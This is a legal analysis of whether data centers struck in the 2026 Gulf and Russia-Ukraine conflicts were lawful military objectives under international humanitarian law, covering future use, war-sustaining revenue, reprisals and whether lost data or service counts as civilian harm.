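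Alcala and Nasu give contracts more weight, arguing that a contract for the military use of a center's equipment can be sufficient evidence of intended future use. Their view conflicts with Klonowska and Schmitt's less than it first seems to. Unlike a general agreement to sell cloud services to a defense ministry, which is evidence about the company, a contract that commits specific machines in a specific building to an army is evidence about that building.

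### Backup copies

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker gains a definite advantage by destroying one copy of the enemy's data when other copies survive. Klonowska and Schmitt consider the advantage definite, though limited because the enemy can still reach the data, and they take its small size into account when weighing it against civilian harm. Alcala and Nasu are more doubtful. They argue that a server holding sensitive satellite images may contribute to military action, but that destroying it might not provide the required advantage if the same images are stored elsewhere. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, holds that military advantage must be assessed independently of redundancy.

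Suppose an army keeps identical satellite images at three sites and can switch between them in seconds. An attacker destroys one site, and the army's analysts notice nothing. It is hard to see a concrete and perceptible advantage in this. The army has one fewer spare, but that matters only if the other sites fail too. If the attacker is about to strike those as well, the first strike is a real step towards depriving the army of the images. Otherwise, the benefit is close to the speculative kind that Klonowska and Schmitt themselves exclude. Destroying one of a hundred trucks is plainly an advantage because it reduces how much the army can carry, whereas destroying one copy of an image leaves the army with the same information.

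Their view is much stronger when the site provides computing power. An army can easily copy its targeting software, but it cannot copy the chips. If the chips at one site are destroyed, the work has to move to other sites, which may be full or slower. A strike then reduces what the enemy can do even if no data are lost. The military advantage disappears only if enough suitable capacity is idle elsewhere.

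Alcala and Nasu's approach fits the case of the identical images better. If one applied it rigidly, though, an army could spread an essential system over ten sites and argue that none was a lawful target because of the other nine. But Alcala and Nasu write only that redundancy might remove the advantage, and they admit that the internet's ability to reroute work makes the question difficult.

UNIDIR's rule would be the easiest to apply, since attackers rarely know what backups the enemy has. But UNIDIR gives no reasons for it, and it is hard to reconcile with a treaty that requires attackers to judge the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, which include any working backup. An attacker who applied the rule when weighing civilian harm might also count the full value of the enemy's data as part of that advantage, even though the strike would destroy only one copy.

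The 2026 strikes suggest that the answer can change within days. When Russia hit Datagroup's center in Kyiv, the company said its services kept running from backup sites, so any military gain was probably small. In the Gulf, the March 1 strikes seriously impaired two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). These zones are separate groups of data centers, designed so that one can take over when another fails. Each successful strike makes the surviving sites more important. The most defensible approach is to count only the backups that the attacker has good reason to believe can do the same work at that time.

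### One building at a time

An attacker has to judge each object separately. In his primer, Schmitt rejects the idea that a country's energy "sector" or transport "network" can be a military objective. Showing that one bridge qualifies does not show that the next one does. If a site has several separate buildings, only those in military use can qualify. Schmitt's example is a fuel depot where some tanks hold military fuel and the others do not. The same reasoning would apply to a data center campus with four separate server halls.

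The majority approach is less protective within a single building, because the whole structure becomes a military objective once any part of it contributes effectively to military action. Schmitt is in the minority who would keep the rest civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and strike only that part. Alcala and Nasu also start by treating the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications separately, but they accept that military work on the servers can make the facilities around them targetable.

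Most of the recent argument about this rule concerns warehouses. In July 2026, Ukrainian drones began striking warehouses owned by Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. The first wave killed eight employees and injured more than 70. By late August, Ukraine had struck more than 20 of the company's roughly 200 major sites.

President Zelensky said that the warehouses hit in the first wave of strikes supplied "sanctioned components for drone production and navigation equipment," which is a claim about the present use of particular buildings. Schmitt, writing shortly after those strikes, reasoned that if the claim was true, the warehouses were making an effective contribution. He distinguished warehouses that regularly sent parts to military users from those that only stocked electronics an army might later buy.

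A month later, Davit Khachatryan's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026) examined the whole campaign and was more critical. By then Zelensky was calling the strikes "long-range sanctions" and defending them by saying that Wildberries enables the sale of tactical military items. Khachatryan argues that, unlike sanctions, which apply to companies, targeting law applies to objects. Commanders may sometimes assess the parts of an air defense network together because a military function connects them, but the Wildberries warehouses are connected only by their owner. Khachatryan also cites a Ukrainian cyber operation against the retailer's payment and customer service systems, which have nothing to do with drone parts. This suggests that Ukraine was aiming at the company as a whole.

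Wildberries is a marketplace where independent sellers offer goods to anyone, and Khachatryan contends that Ukraine never alleged state procurement through its warehouses. This may be too strong, since Khachatryan also reports Zelensky's statement that the centers were involved in supplying the Russian military with drone components, which comes close to such an allegation. But Zelensky's statement concerned the first warehouses, and proof about those would not cover twenty others. Khachatryan does accept that a commander who has verified military use at many sites may consider this when judging another one, provided that the evidence is strong and current.

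Supporters of the strikes start instead from Russia's own conduct. The Kyiv Independent's *Is Wildberries a legitimate military target?* begins by pointing out that Russia has systematically attacked the Ukrainian delivery company Nova Poshta. Meduza reported that Ruslan Leviev, a co-founder of the Conflict Intelligence Team, which investigates the war, called both the Russian and the Ukrainian attacks war crimes. The comparison with Nova Poshta may explain Ukraine's decision, but it is not evidence of what any Wildberries warehouse was doing.

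Data centers differ from warehouses in that one cloud service may run on several sites at once. If an army's targeting system runs this way, each of those sites may be in military use, and an attacker could assess them together using one body of evidence. But that evidence would have to show that the military system runs on each site. It would not be enough that the sites belong to the same provider or are connected by a cable.

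### Doubt about a site's use

Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure whether an object is a military objective must treat it as civilian. Article 52(3) of the Protocol states this presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The current US manual similarly requires commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective.

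The presumption does not require absolute certainty, and no treaty expresses the required confidence as a percentage. Klonowska and Schmitt describe a scale from speculation to certainty. How much confidence an attacker needs depends on how valuable the intended effect is, how likely the strike is to achieve it, how uncertain the information is, and how much civilians would suffer from a mistake. A shared cloud site that serves banks and hospitals would call for strong evidence, because a mistake could do a great deal of harm. If the doubt is too great, an attack is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

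Evidence of how a data center is being used is unusually hard to obtain. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that even providers may not know which services a particular center supports. The Intercept reported that Google executives worried they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using the company's cloud. If an attacker cannot find out what a site does, the site keeps its civilian status. Buzatu rejects two shortcuts. One is to ignore military work whenever civilians share the site, which would overlook a real contribution to the enemy's operations. The other is to treat a data center as military once it does any militarily relevant work, which would go against the presumption of civilian status where doubt remains.

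This rule does to some extent reward an enemy who hides military computing among civilian customers, as armies may object. But allowing attacks wherever military use can't be ruled out would expose almost every large commercial data center in a country at war, because outsiders can rule it out at very few of them.

Whether a strike was lawful depends on what the attacker reasonably knew at the time, and much of this may be secret. A strike may therefore have been lawful even if there is no public proof that the site was military, but the attacker's statement that it was does not establish that the strike was lawful.

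### The sites struck in 2026

The public evidence suggests that the two Amazon sites in the UAE were civilian objects. Neither Buzatu nor UNIDIR found public information establishing that the sites were doing military work. Klonowska and Schmitt would accept that striking the Gulf sites gave Iran a definite advantage if American or other forces relied on them at all for operations in the region. They do not know whether any forces did, but they conclude that the strikes violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if no forces relied on the sites or were almost certain to start.

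Iran reportedly said it struck the data centers to find out what they did. That explanation makes its legal position worse, because an attacker must establish a site's role before attacking it. Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran struck because its enemies might have been using the sites. The question would then be how much doubt Iran had about this.

Moffet and Travers go further and call the Iranian attacks "likely war crimes". They see no indication that the sites were used for military AI work or would be, and no public information to support Iran's claim. This is a reasonable basis for suspecting an unlawful attack, but a weaker one for a criminal finding, which would depend on what the people who ordered the strikes knew and intended. Moffet and Travers also argue that a strike could be indiscriminate even if the sites did have military users, because a bomb cannot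 hit only those users' servers. But on the majority view described above, a building with a military use is itself the military objective, so the harm to its other users would be a matter of proportionality.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that Iranian forces unlawfully targeted civilian objects such as financial centers, and that American ownership or ties do not by themselves make a company a legitimate target. It was responding partly to a list of American investment and consulting firms that an outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards had published. Its conclusions concern Iran's wider campaign, not the data centers specifically, but the principle about ownership also undermines any claim that Amazon's nationality made its Gulf data centers lawful targets.

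In Bahrain, by contrast, debris from a nearby strike damaged the Amazon site on March 1, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. If Iran was aiming at something else, the attack could be lawful even if the data center was not a military objective. That would depend on the actual target and on whether Iran should have expected excessive damage around it.

Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, and they find too little information to judge those strikes. The same applies to the later strike on Bank Sepah's data center. The bank's state ownership does not show that its computers were supporting Iran's armed forces.

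Russia's stated reasons for treating the Kyiv sites as targets were at least relevant to the legal test. A building that processes intelligence for the Ukrainian army would make an effective contribution to military action, and one that carries soldiers' communications probably would too. But without evidence about individual buildings, the claim about soldiers' internet access could apply to almost any telecom company in Ukraine. The Kyiv sites' status as military objectives remains unproven.

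A more basic weakness in Ukraine's public case for striking Yandex is that its leaders described the strikes mainly as a response to Russian attacks, which does not show what the Yandex sites contributed to Russia's forces. The companies' links with the state do not show this either. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), from a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, found that only about 5 percent of Russian public-sector internet domains appear to depend directly on Yandex. This figure does not measure military use, which could be higher or lower, and Ukraine may have intelligence it has not released.

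*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both countries' justifications. According to the pro-Russian outlet ANNA News, the paper considers that Ukraine's strikes may violate IHL because Ukraine has not confirmed that the sites had military uses, but the outlet's headline says outright that Ukraine is violating international law. The more cautious version fits the public record better. Ukraine could still show that a particular Yandex building was supporting Russian forces when the drones hit it, but would have to do so separately for Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir.

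## Can possible future use, economic value or retaliation justify a strike?

For most of the data centers struck in 2026, there is no public proof of military use. Without such proof, an attacker may argue instead that the enemy's armed forces were going to use the site, that its earnings help pay for the war, or that the strike answered an unlawful attack by the other side. Expected military use can justify a strike if the evidence is good enough. Most states and scholars reject the argument about earnings, and retaliation hardly ever makes it lawful to attack a civilian building.

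### Future use

The law does not make an attacker wait until military use begins, because an object can qualify by its "purpose", or intended future use.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2005), an arbitration decision on claims arising from the two countries' war, held by a majority that an Eritrean power station was a lawful target even though it was still being tested. Ethiopian jets had bombed the newly built Hirgigo plant, about ten kilometers from the port of Massawa, on May 28, 2000, near the end of the two-year war. Massawa's port and naval base were military objectives, and Hirgigo was intended to replace the town's existing plant, which an Eritrean electricity official had described as old and "on its last legs". The Commission agreed with Ethiopia that a state at war need not wait for such a plant to start operating.

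There was evidence that the plant at Hirgigo would be used for a particular purpose. It is harder to say what an attacker needs to know when the enemy's army could use an object but has no known plan to do so.

The International Law Association's *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017) sets a fairly demanding standard for judging future use. There must be clear indications that the enemy will use the specific object, not just objects of its class, for military action. The information must be objective and good enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the military use will happen. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is not necessary. For example, an attacker could rely on knowledge that the enemy has decided to use the object, even if it has not yet done so, but could not rely on its own worst-case scenario.

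The Association's study group applies this to the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain used merchant ships to carry troops and equipment to the islands. A government order allowed Britain to require its merchant ships to help. Ships became military objectives when they carried troops. But the group reasons that if the order was worded generally, it did not make the rest of the merchant fleet a target. Argentina would have had to determine which ships the government was going to take. The same reasoning should apply to a law that lets a government requisition data centers in wartime, since such a law does not identify any building.

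### Computing power as a reason to attack

In their Lieber Institute article, Alcala and Nasu would allow attacks on a wider range of computers. They consider what the machines can do, as well as contracts and ownership, which can show what the enemy intends. They write that servers with "the specific capabilities to serve a military interest" could qualify as military targets even if no armed forces are using them. Their main example is specialized computers with exceptionally high processing power, which an army might need to simulate battles in real time.

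They base this on state practice. According to their historical study, states have long regarded some seemingly civilian infrastructure, including oil refineries, as legitimate targets because of its design or military potential.

A practical argument also supports their view. Converting a car factory to build tanks takes months and is visible to the enemy, whereas loading military software onto a civilian computing cluster may take hours and would not show up in satellite images. An attacker who waits for proof may get it too late or never. Alcala and Nasu make a similar point about 3D printers, which can switch from making medical prosthetics to making fighter jet components when someone loads a different file. The stakes are also rising because access to computing power, according to UNIDIR, enables AI-driven capabilities.

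However, almost any modern cluster can switch to military work in this way, so the ease of switching does not tell an attacker which ones the army will actually take over. Schmitt's July primer for Just Security rejects "mere capacity for conversion to military use" as a ground for attack. If the possibility of future use were enough, Schmitt writes, the number of targets would be astronomical. (Schmitt also belonged to the International Law Association's study group, so these are not two fully independent opinions.)

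The practice of bombing refineries gives only limited support for attacking unused computers. In wartime a refinery is usually already producing fuel, often for the army, so a state that bombs one may be relying on its present use. For instance, Just Security's *Targeting Enemy Logistics* describes the refineries near Ploesti, Romania, which Allied bombers attacked in 1943, as a critical source of the Axis powers' military fuel. Alcala and Nasu's example of a powerful computer, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is also already in use, supporting simulations for the US nuclear weapons program. It shows how useful a supercomputer can be to a state's military, but not that an unused one is a lawful target.

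Alcala and Nasu reject any presumption that data centers are military targets. They also accept that specialized computers, however valuable, may not qualify as military targets if the enemy has several alternatives.

### An idle cluster of AI chips

Suppose a private company in a country at war has just installed 20,000 AI chips in a new building. The power is on, but no customer has started using the chips. The table shows how each approach would probably treat the building, assuming that destroying it would otherwise bring a definite military advantage.

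| What the attacker knows | Alcala and Nasu | Study group and Schmitt |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are powerful, but the army has plenty of alternatives | Civilian | Civilian |
| The chips are powerful, and the army has no good alternative | Possibly a target | Civilian |
| The government may requisition any data center | Depends on capability and alternatives | Civilian |
| The army has a contract reserving these chips | Target | Probably a target |
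| The army has decided to move its targeting software there next week | Target | Target |

The two approaches disagree mainly about cases where a cluster is powerful and hard to replace, but the attacker has no evidence that the enemy plans to use it. Suppose the attacker has just destroyed the enemy army's computing center, and this cluster is the only one in the country that could take over the work. Alcala and Nasu's reasoning would probably permit a strike. Under the study group's test, the lack of alternatives would not be enough by itself. But if the army had moved into a commercial cluster after each earlier strike, that pattern would be evidence of its intent, and a reasonable commander could conclude that it was about to do so again.

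The study group and Schmitt have the better interpretation. The treaty's word "purpose" refers to an intention, and processing power is not evidence of one. When a company builds a cluster to train AI models, that does not show that the army intends to use the chips. An attacker applying the stricter test will sometimes miss a real conversion to military use, but a looser test would expose every large AI cluster to attack in a country at war that has few of them.

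Those who take the stricter view word the test differently. The study group requires "reasonable certainty", while Klonowska and Schmitt, in their March article for Just Security, ask whether the armed forces would "almost certainly" use the site. The difference could matter in a close case, such as an unsigned contract, but capacity alone would fail both tests.

Under Alcala and Nasu's approach, Western sanctions would have the strange effect of reducing the legal protection of civilian computers in Russia. The sanctions make advanced chips hard to replace, so the army would have few alternatives to any large cluster, and each one would be easier to justify as a target. If Ukraine attacked Sberbank's Balakovo site only to hold back Russian AI, as Reuters suggested, the attack fails the stricter test, which would require evidence that the armed forces were using the site or were going to.

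### Economic value

The United States interprets the definition of a military objective to include objects that contribute to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". Under this war-sustaining theory, an attacker may destroy oil destined for export because the revenue helps the enemy keep fighting, even if no soldier would have used the oil. The US *Law of War Manual* defends this by arguing that an object need not contribute to a specific military operation or offer immediate tactical gains.

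A refinery that makes fuel for tanks is a military objective because of its use, regardless of its revenue, so supplies that armed forces consume are not in dispute. According to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate*, the controversy is most acute over oil for export or commercial markets.

The International Law Association thinks the theory grew out of the American Civil War and economic warfare at sea. It became prominent again when President Obama applied it to Islamic State. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University who wrote about that decision in 2016, acknowledges that many international lawyers had long considered such economic targets off-limits. But he also reports that the United States and other countries have a long-standing practice of attacking them.

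The best defense of the American position may be W. Casey Biggerstaff's argument, in *What's in a Name?* (*International Law Studies*, vol. 108, 2026), that critics have misunderstood it. Biggerstaff argues that the United States applies the usual two-part test to economic targets, not a separate, looser one, and that "war-sustaining" describes one way an economic object can be connected to military operations. If so, an attacker would have to show that cutting off a particular source of income will weaken the enemy's forces. This could be plausible for an armed group that gets its income from a few oil wells and spends most of it on fighters.

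Most states and scholars still reject the theory, according to Just Security. Schmitt gives two reasons. Almost every productive activity in a country helps sustain its war effort, so the theory could expose nearly the whole economy to attack. The military effect of lost revenue is also uncertain, because it depends on markets, budgets and procurement decisions. A government that loses oil income may borrow, raise taxes or cut pensions before it buys fewer missiles.

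The study group finds no indication in state practice that objects qualify as military objectives merely because they sustain the war effort. It considers blockade the only lawful method of warfare for targeting an enemy's war-sustaining effort. The group's claim about practice is hard to reconcile with Goodman's account, but American practice has been inconsistent. During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, the US government condemned the sinking of neutral tankers carrying oil out of the region, although both sides could have argued that they were depriving the enemy of revenue.

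Biggerstaff's reading makes the American position easier to defend but less distinctive. If the two-part test applies in full, an industry should not qualify as a military objective merely because it pays taxes to a state at war. The remaining dispute is mainly about the few sources of revenue that demonstrably fund a large part of the enemy's fighting.

### What the theory would mean for cloud companies

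Under the majority view, a cloud company's earnings never make its data centers lawful targets. Under the war-sustaining theory, an attacker would have to trace how the money reaches the armed forces. Customers pay the company, which pays part of its profits in tax, and the government spends part of that tax on its armed forces. A strike on one data center would affect the war budget only after all these steps. Some customers might also move to another provider that pays taxes to the same government.

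Revenue from military contracts is an even weaker argument for a strike. When a defense ministry rents computing power, money moves from the war budget to the company. The army benefits from the computing it receives, and that benefit should be assessed as military use.

The American theory would be more dangerous for a country that exported computing power as others export oil. If a state at war earned a third of its public revenue by renting AI chips to foreign companies, the theory might cover the data centers that earned the money, even if the customers were all film studios and hospitals. The Gulf states' efforts to attract AI companies could eventually put one of them in a similar position, though probably on a smaller scale.

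IHL gives both sides of a conflict the same rights, so an enemy of the United States could use the same reasoning to justify strikes on commercial data centers run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine already use arguments of this kind. Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way*, an opinion article by the former Norwegian defense attaché Hans Petter Midttun, says Ukraine has adopted the term "military-economic" targets. The category includes oil facilities that supply the army, which is a ground for attack that the law accepts, and earn export revenue, which is a ground that most states reject. Russia argues that damaging Ukraine's energy system, ports and trade weakens Ukraine's economy and its ability to sustain operations.

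Midttun correctly says that legality depends on evidence about each target, and thinks Ukraine's strikes appear lawful. But the article gives little evidence about individual sites. It also ends by contrasting the aggressor with the victim, a distinction that does not affect the targeting rules.

### Pressure to end the war

The Hirgigo decision contains a broader argument for economic targets. The Claims Commission reasoned that destroying a large power plant built to supply a port and naval base would bring a distinct military advantage. It added that the plant's economic importance was also evidence of an advantage, because Ethiopia was trying to force Eritrea to agree to end the war. The *Partial Award* says there could be "few military advantages more evident than effective pressure to end an armed conflict".

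Schmitt objects that counting such pressure removes the word "military" from "military advantage". A purely political, economic or psychological advantage does not meet the definition, nor does the general aim of making the enemy give up. The study group rejects the remark for the same reason and does not regard a change in the enemy's negotiating position as a military advantage.

This criticism seems right. Governments may come under pressure when their civilians suffer, so on the Commission's reasoning an attack could gain military value by hurting civilians more. On that reasoning, shutting down a country's banks and phone networks would add to the military value of a strike on a data center.

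The remark can be read more narrowly, because the Commission referred to economic losses "from attacks against military objectives", which suggests that the target must already be lawful on other grounds. An object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage, so on this reading economic losses cannot supply the advantage that makes the target lawful. The Commission probably did not need the argument, because it had already found an advantage in the plant's connection with the naval base. The decision was not unanimous, and the Commission's president wrote a separate opinion.

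Ukraine has used similar language about its own campaign. On June 25, 2026, Zelensky announced a 40-day operation by the Ukrainian Security Service to influence Russia "in order to press for an end to the war", Euromaidan Press reports. A state may pursue this aim by attacking military objectives, but the aim does not make a civilian data center a military objective. The announcement came more than three months before the strikes on Yandex, so it is weak evidence of why Ukraine chose those sites.

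### Retaliation

A belligerent reprisal is an act that would normally violate IHL, but that a state commits to make its enemy stop violating IHL. For example, if one state keeps bombing its neighbor's hospitals, the neighbor might destroy a civilian data center and announce that it will stop such attacks when the bombing stops. The aim must be to enforce the law, so revenge does not qualify.

Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, provides that civilian objects "shall not be the object of attack or of reprisals". Neither state may therefore attack a civilian data center as a reprisal, even if the other has repeatedly done the same.

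The law is less certain for states outside the Protocol, including Iran, Israel and the United States. The US *Law of War Manual* disputes that customary law bans reprisals against civilian objects, and the ICRC has not asserted that customary law bans them altogether. Supporters of reprisals usually argue that they deter violations. No international police force can stop a state from bombing civilian buildings, so fear of similar treatment may be the victim's best protection. However, reprisals harm people who had no part in the original violation. The enemy will also often deny that it violated anything, call the reprisal a crime and respond with its own reprisal.

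Customary law allows reprisals only under strict conditions, which Just Security sets out:

- The victim must first demand that the enemy stop its unlawful conduct.
- It must have exhausted other ways of making the enemy comply.
- It must warn the enemy and allow it an opportunity to comply.
- The reprisal must be proportionate.
- Only very senior authorities may approve it.
- Only the victim state may carry it out, and only against the state responsible for the violation.

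Schmitt finds that the exchanges between Iran and its enemies do not meet these conditions. For example, Iran could not cite American violations to justify attacking a desalination plant in Kuwait. In July, President Trump threatened to bomb an Iranian bridge or power plant each time Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Schmitt considers this an apparent threat of reprisal. He regards it as unlawful unless the target was a military objective, partly because the United States was not the victim of the violations.

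The Amazon data centers in the Gulf would raise the same problems. The UAE and Bahrain were not responsible for any American or Israeli violations that Iran may have been answering, and American ownership of the buildings probably does not change that. The first strikes came one day after the war began, which left almost no time for a demand and a warning. State media threatened American companies on March 31, but the reported strike in Bahrain followed the next day.

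### Ukraine's response in kind

When Zelensky described the Sasovo strike as a response in kind, he also mentioned Russian strikes on the towns of Pryluky and Kramatorsk. Meduza reports that these killed 29 and more than 30 people, respectively. Zelensky said Ukraine would respond to those strikes too, but would never target children.

Under Article 52(1), a response in kind does not legally justify attacking a civilian object. Zelensky may not have meant to offer a legal justification, since he does not claim a right of reprisal in his reported remarks to journalists.

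If the treaty ban did not exist, Ukraine would meet some of the customary conditions. It was the victim of the Russian strikes, it directed its own strikes at Russia, and its president's public defense of the campaign suggests approval at the highest level. But Ukraine would also have to show that Russia's earlier strikes were unlawful, which depends partly on what the Kyiv data centers were doing. The reports also mention no specific demand that Russia stop attacking data centers.

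The closest thing to a warning came on May 10, when Zelensky said that Ukraine's "sanctions", meaning missile and drone strikes, would be "immediate and tangible" if Russia returned to full-scale warfare. A return to full-scale warfare is not in itself a violation of IHL, and he made the statement about four months before Russia's first reported strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

Ukraine struck Sasovo less than a month after those first strikes, which left little time to exhaust other means. But after more than four years of full-scale war, Ukraine's government could reasonably doubt that another protest would have changed Russia's behavior. Proportionality is hard to judge without knowing how much damage Russia did.

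A retaliatory motive does not make a strike unlawful. If the Yandex sites were military objectives, Ukraine did not need to justify attacking them as a reprisal, and its desire to retaliate would explain only the timing. It still had to comply with the rules on civilian harm and precautions.

If the data center Russia hit in Dnipro in December was civilian, the damage Ukraine's October strikes did to Yandex would not justify the attack either.

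## Which civilian losses count when a data center goes down?

Even if a data center is a military objective, an attacker must estimate the harm to civilians before striking it. The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I lists "loss of civilian life, injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects", or a combination of these. Some losses plainly fit that list, such as the death of a technician, injuries to people in the apartment block next door or a fire that destroys a neighboring warehouse.

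Most civilians who noticed the 2026 attacks were far from any explosion. They lost the use of an app, an account or a file, none of which appears in the treaty.

### What civilians lost in 2026

In the UAE, more than 109 of Amazon's cloud services failed or ran badly after March 1, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* (2026). The figure counts Amazon's own products, such as storage and databases, so it is a poor measure of how many people the outage affected.

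Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and its contact center, and told customers with urgent transactions to visit a branch. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* (2026) points out that visiting a branch was impractical for thousands of manual workers who depend on their phones to access their wages and send money home. O'Donnell's *Banking app outages hit customers* (2026) reported outages at other companies, including the bank Emirates NBD, the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay, and the taxi and delivery app Careem. Government bodies also relied on the damaged services, according to The National (2026).

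Some customers lost their data for good. On September 15 Amazon said it could not restore data kept only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, explains that Bahrain fared worse because a second zone failed there in April, taking the whole region offline. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach. Unlike Yandex, Amazon gave no total for the lost data in these statements.

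The Yandex outages in October affected a wider range of everyday services. Some Yandex Pay users said the company had frozen all their funds. "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food," one of them said, according to Meduza (2026). People also had trouble reaching news sites, the online services of Pulkovo airport in St. Petersburg, and continuous glucose monitoring services, which people with diabetes use to track their blood sugar through a sensor on the skin. Meduza does not report harm to any patient. The strikes also reportedly forced arbitration courts, which hear commercial disputes in Russia, to cancel or postpone sessions (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

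People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan also could not order taxis or food through Yandex, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems. The proportionality rule refers to civilians without mentioning nationality, so an injury in Kazakhstan should count as much as one in Moscow.

### Is data an object?

If data is an object, wiping a town's property records damages a civilian object, even if nobody gets hurt. Otherwise, an attacker has to count only the wrecked servers and any physical harm that follows from losing the records.

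The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) records a disagreement among its experts over whether data counts as an object under the targeting rules. The majority relied on an ICRC commentary that describes an object as something "visible and tangible". Because data is neither, they concluded that the rules cover an operation against data only if it stops a system from working and somebody has to replace physical parts. A minority replied that armed forces could then delete valuable civilian datasets freely, which would contradict the law's purpose of protecting civilians. The majority thought the minority was describing the law as it ought to be, not as it is.

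Mačák (2015), in *Military Objectives 2.0*, sides with the minority. The majority relied on the "ordinary meaning" of "object" without defining it. International law also requires an interpreter to consider a treaty's context and purpose, and Mačák argues that ordinary meaning, context and purpose all support treating data as an object, because people can alter and destroy it. He also rejects the demand for supporting state practice, which he considers the wrong standard for interpreting a word in an existing treaty.

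Mačák's view would also expose some data to attack. Weapons logs and military logistics files could become military objectives, while tax and stock exchange records would have civilian protection. Heather Harrison Dinniss made a similar argument at the same time but limited it to program code, which would leave out most of what a bank or hospital fears losing.

Few governments have taken a position on whether data is an object under international humanitarian law. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for UNIDIR, found only 11 that had. Seven, including France, Germany and Costa Rica, treat data as an object, and two want further study. Israel and Denmark do not treat data as an object, but the study says both accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical objects. The ICRC calls the question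 unresolved but argues that leaving out essential civilian data, such as medical files, bank accounts, tax records and election lists, would create an important gap in protection.

Seven governments are too few to settle the law for everyone, but they have the better argument. Burning a paper archive of births and marriages clearly damages a civilian object. It would be odd if destroying the same records no longer counted as damage once the town had scanned them and thrown the paper away.

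The dispute began with hacking, which can delete files and leave the machines intact. A drone destroys machines as well, so the attacker has some physical damage to count on either view. Biggio and Kastelic imagine malware that causes fires at two data centers, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. On the narrow view, the attacker counts damage to the civilian building and its equipment, while on the broad view it must also count the destroyed records. The same reasoning applies if a drone starts the fire. If the destroyed records were the only copy, they may be worth far more than the servers to the people who depend on them for a pension.

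An attacker who counts data as a civilian loss should give little weight to destroying one of several copies and much more to destroying the last one.

### When a service stops but nothing breaks

A bank's app can stop working even though the bank's offices, cash machines and customers' phones are undamaged. Whether this loss of function counts as "damage" is a separate question from whether data is an object.

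States have mostly discussed loss of function to decide when a cyber operation is an "attack". Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention the issue. Six would require physical effects or something close to them, 12 would accept less, and six have not decided. Israel, which is in the first group, would count a loss of function if it is part of a chain of events leading to physical damage. Its example is a cyber operation that cuts power to a military airfield and makes an aircraft crash. New Zealand would include a loss of function equivalent to what a conventional weapon causes, which Biggio and Kastelic interpret as a permanent loss. France, by contrast, considers it enough that equipment stops providing its service, even temporarily. Japan gives the disabling of a medical institution as an example of an attack.

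A drone strike is an attack whether or not states hold these positions, but the positions affect which harm the attacker has to count. If deliberately disabling a hospital's computers is damage, it is hard to see why disabling them as a side effect would not be. A government could still distinguish the two, since it may want a broad definition of "attack" to restrain hackers without requiring its own air force to count more kinds of incidental harm. The study does not show that all 12 states accept that disabling computers as a side effect counts as damage.

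On the usual view, inconvenience does not count. The *Tallinn Manual* excludes inconvenience, irritation, stress and fear from incidental harm because the treaty lists only death, injury and damage. A Moscow resident who has to take the metro because the taxi app is down has suffered none of these. Counting inconvenience would also be impractical. Almost any attack in a city closes roads, interrupts calls and delays deliveries, and an attacker who had to count every delay could not make a useful estimate of civilian harm.

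The table applies the narrow view, that only physical harm counts, and the broad view, that loss of data or function can also count. It assumes the attacker could foresee each loss.

| Loss | Narrow view | Broad view |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke injures neighbors | Counts | Counts |
| A hospital loses its only copy of patient records | Counts if patients come to harm | Counts |
| Glucose monitoring stops for days | Counts if users come to harm | Probably counts |
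| A payment app stops for an hour | Does not count | Probably an inconvenience |
| Families cannot buy food for a week and fall ill | Counts | Counts |
| A taxi app stops for days | Does not count | Doubtful |

The two views differ less than the debate might suggest, because the most serious outages eventually injure people. The broad view matters most when the harm is large but not physical, such as a court losing its case files, or when nobody can prove that the outage caused a particular death.

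### Hospitals and medical data

Hospitals have stronger protection than other civilian buildings. Under Additional Protocol I, the parties must respect and protect medical units at all times and may not attack them. A medical unit loses this protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian role, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the enemy must normally warn the hospital and give it time to comply before attacking.

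A server room inside a hospital shares the hospital's protection. A commercial data center does not become a medical unit by storing a hospital's files, because the Protocol's definition covers units that work exclusively for medical purposes. A building that a health ministry used only for patient records would be a closer case, because the definition also includes medical depots and pharmaceutical stores, where no patients are treated.

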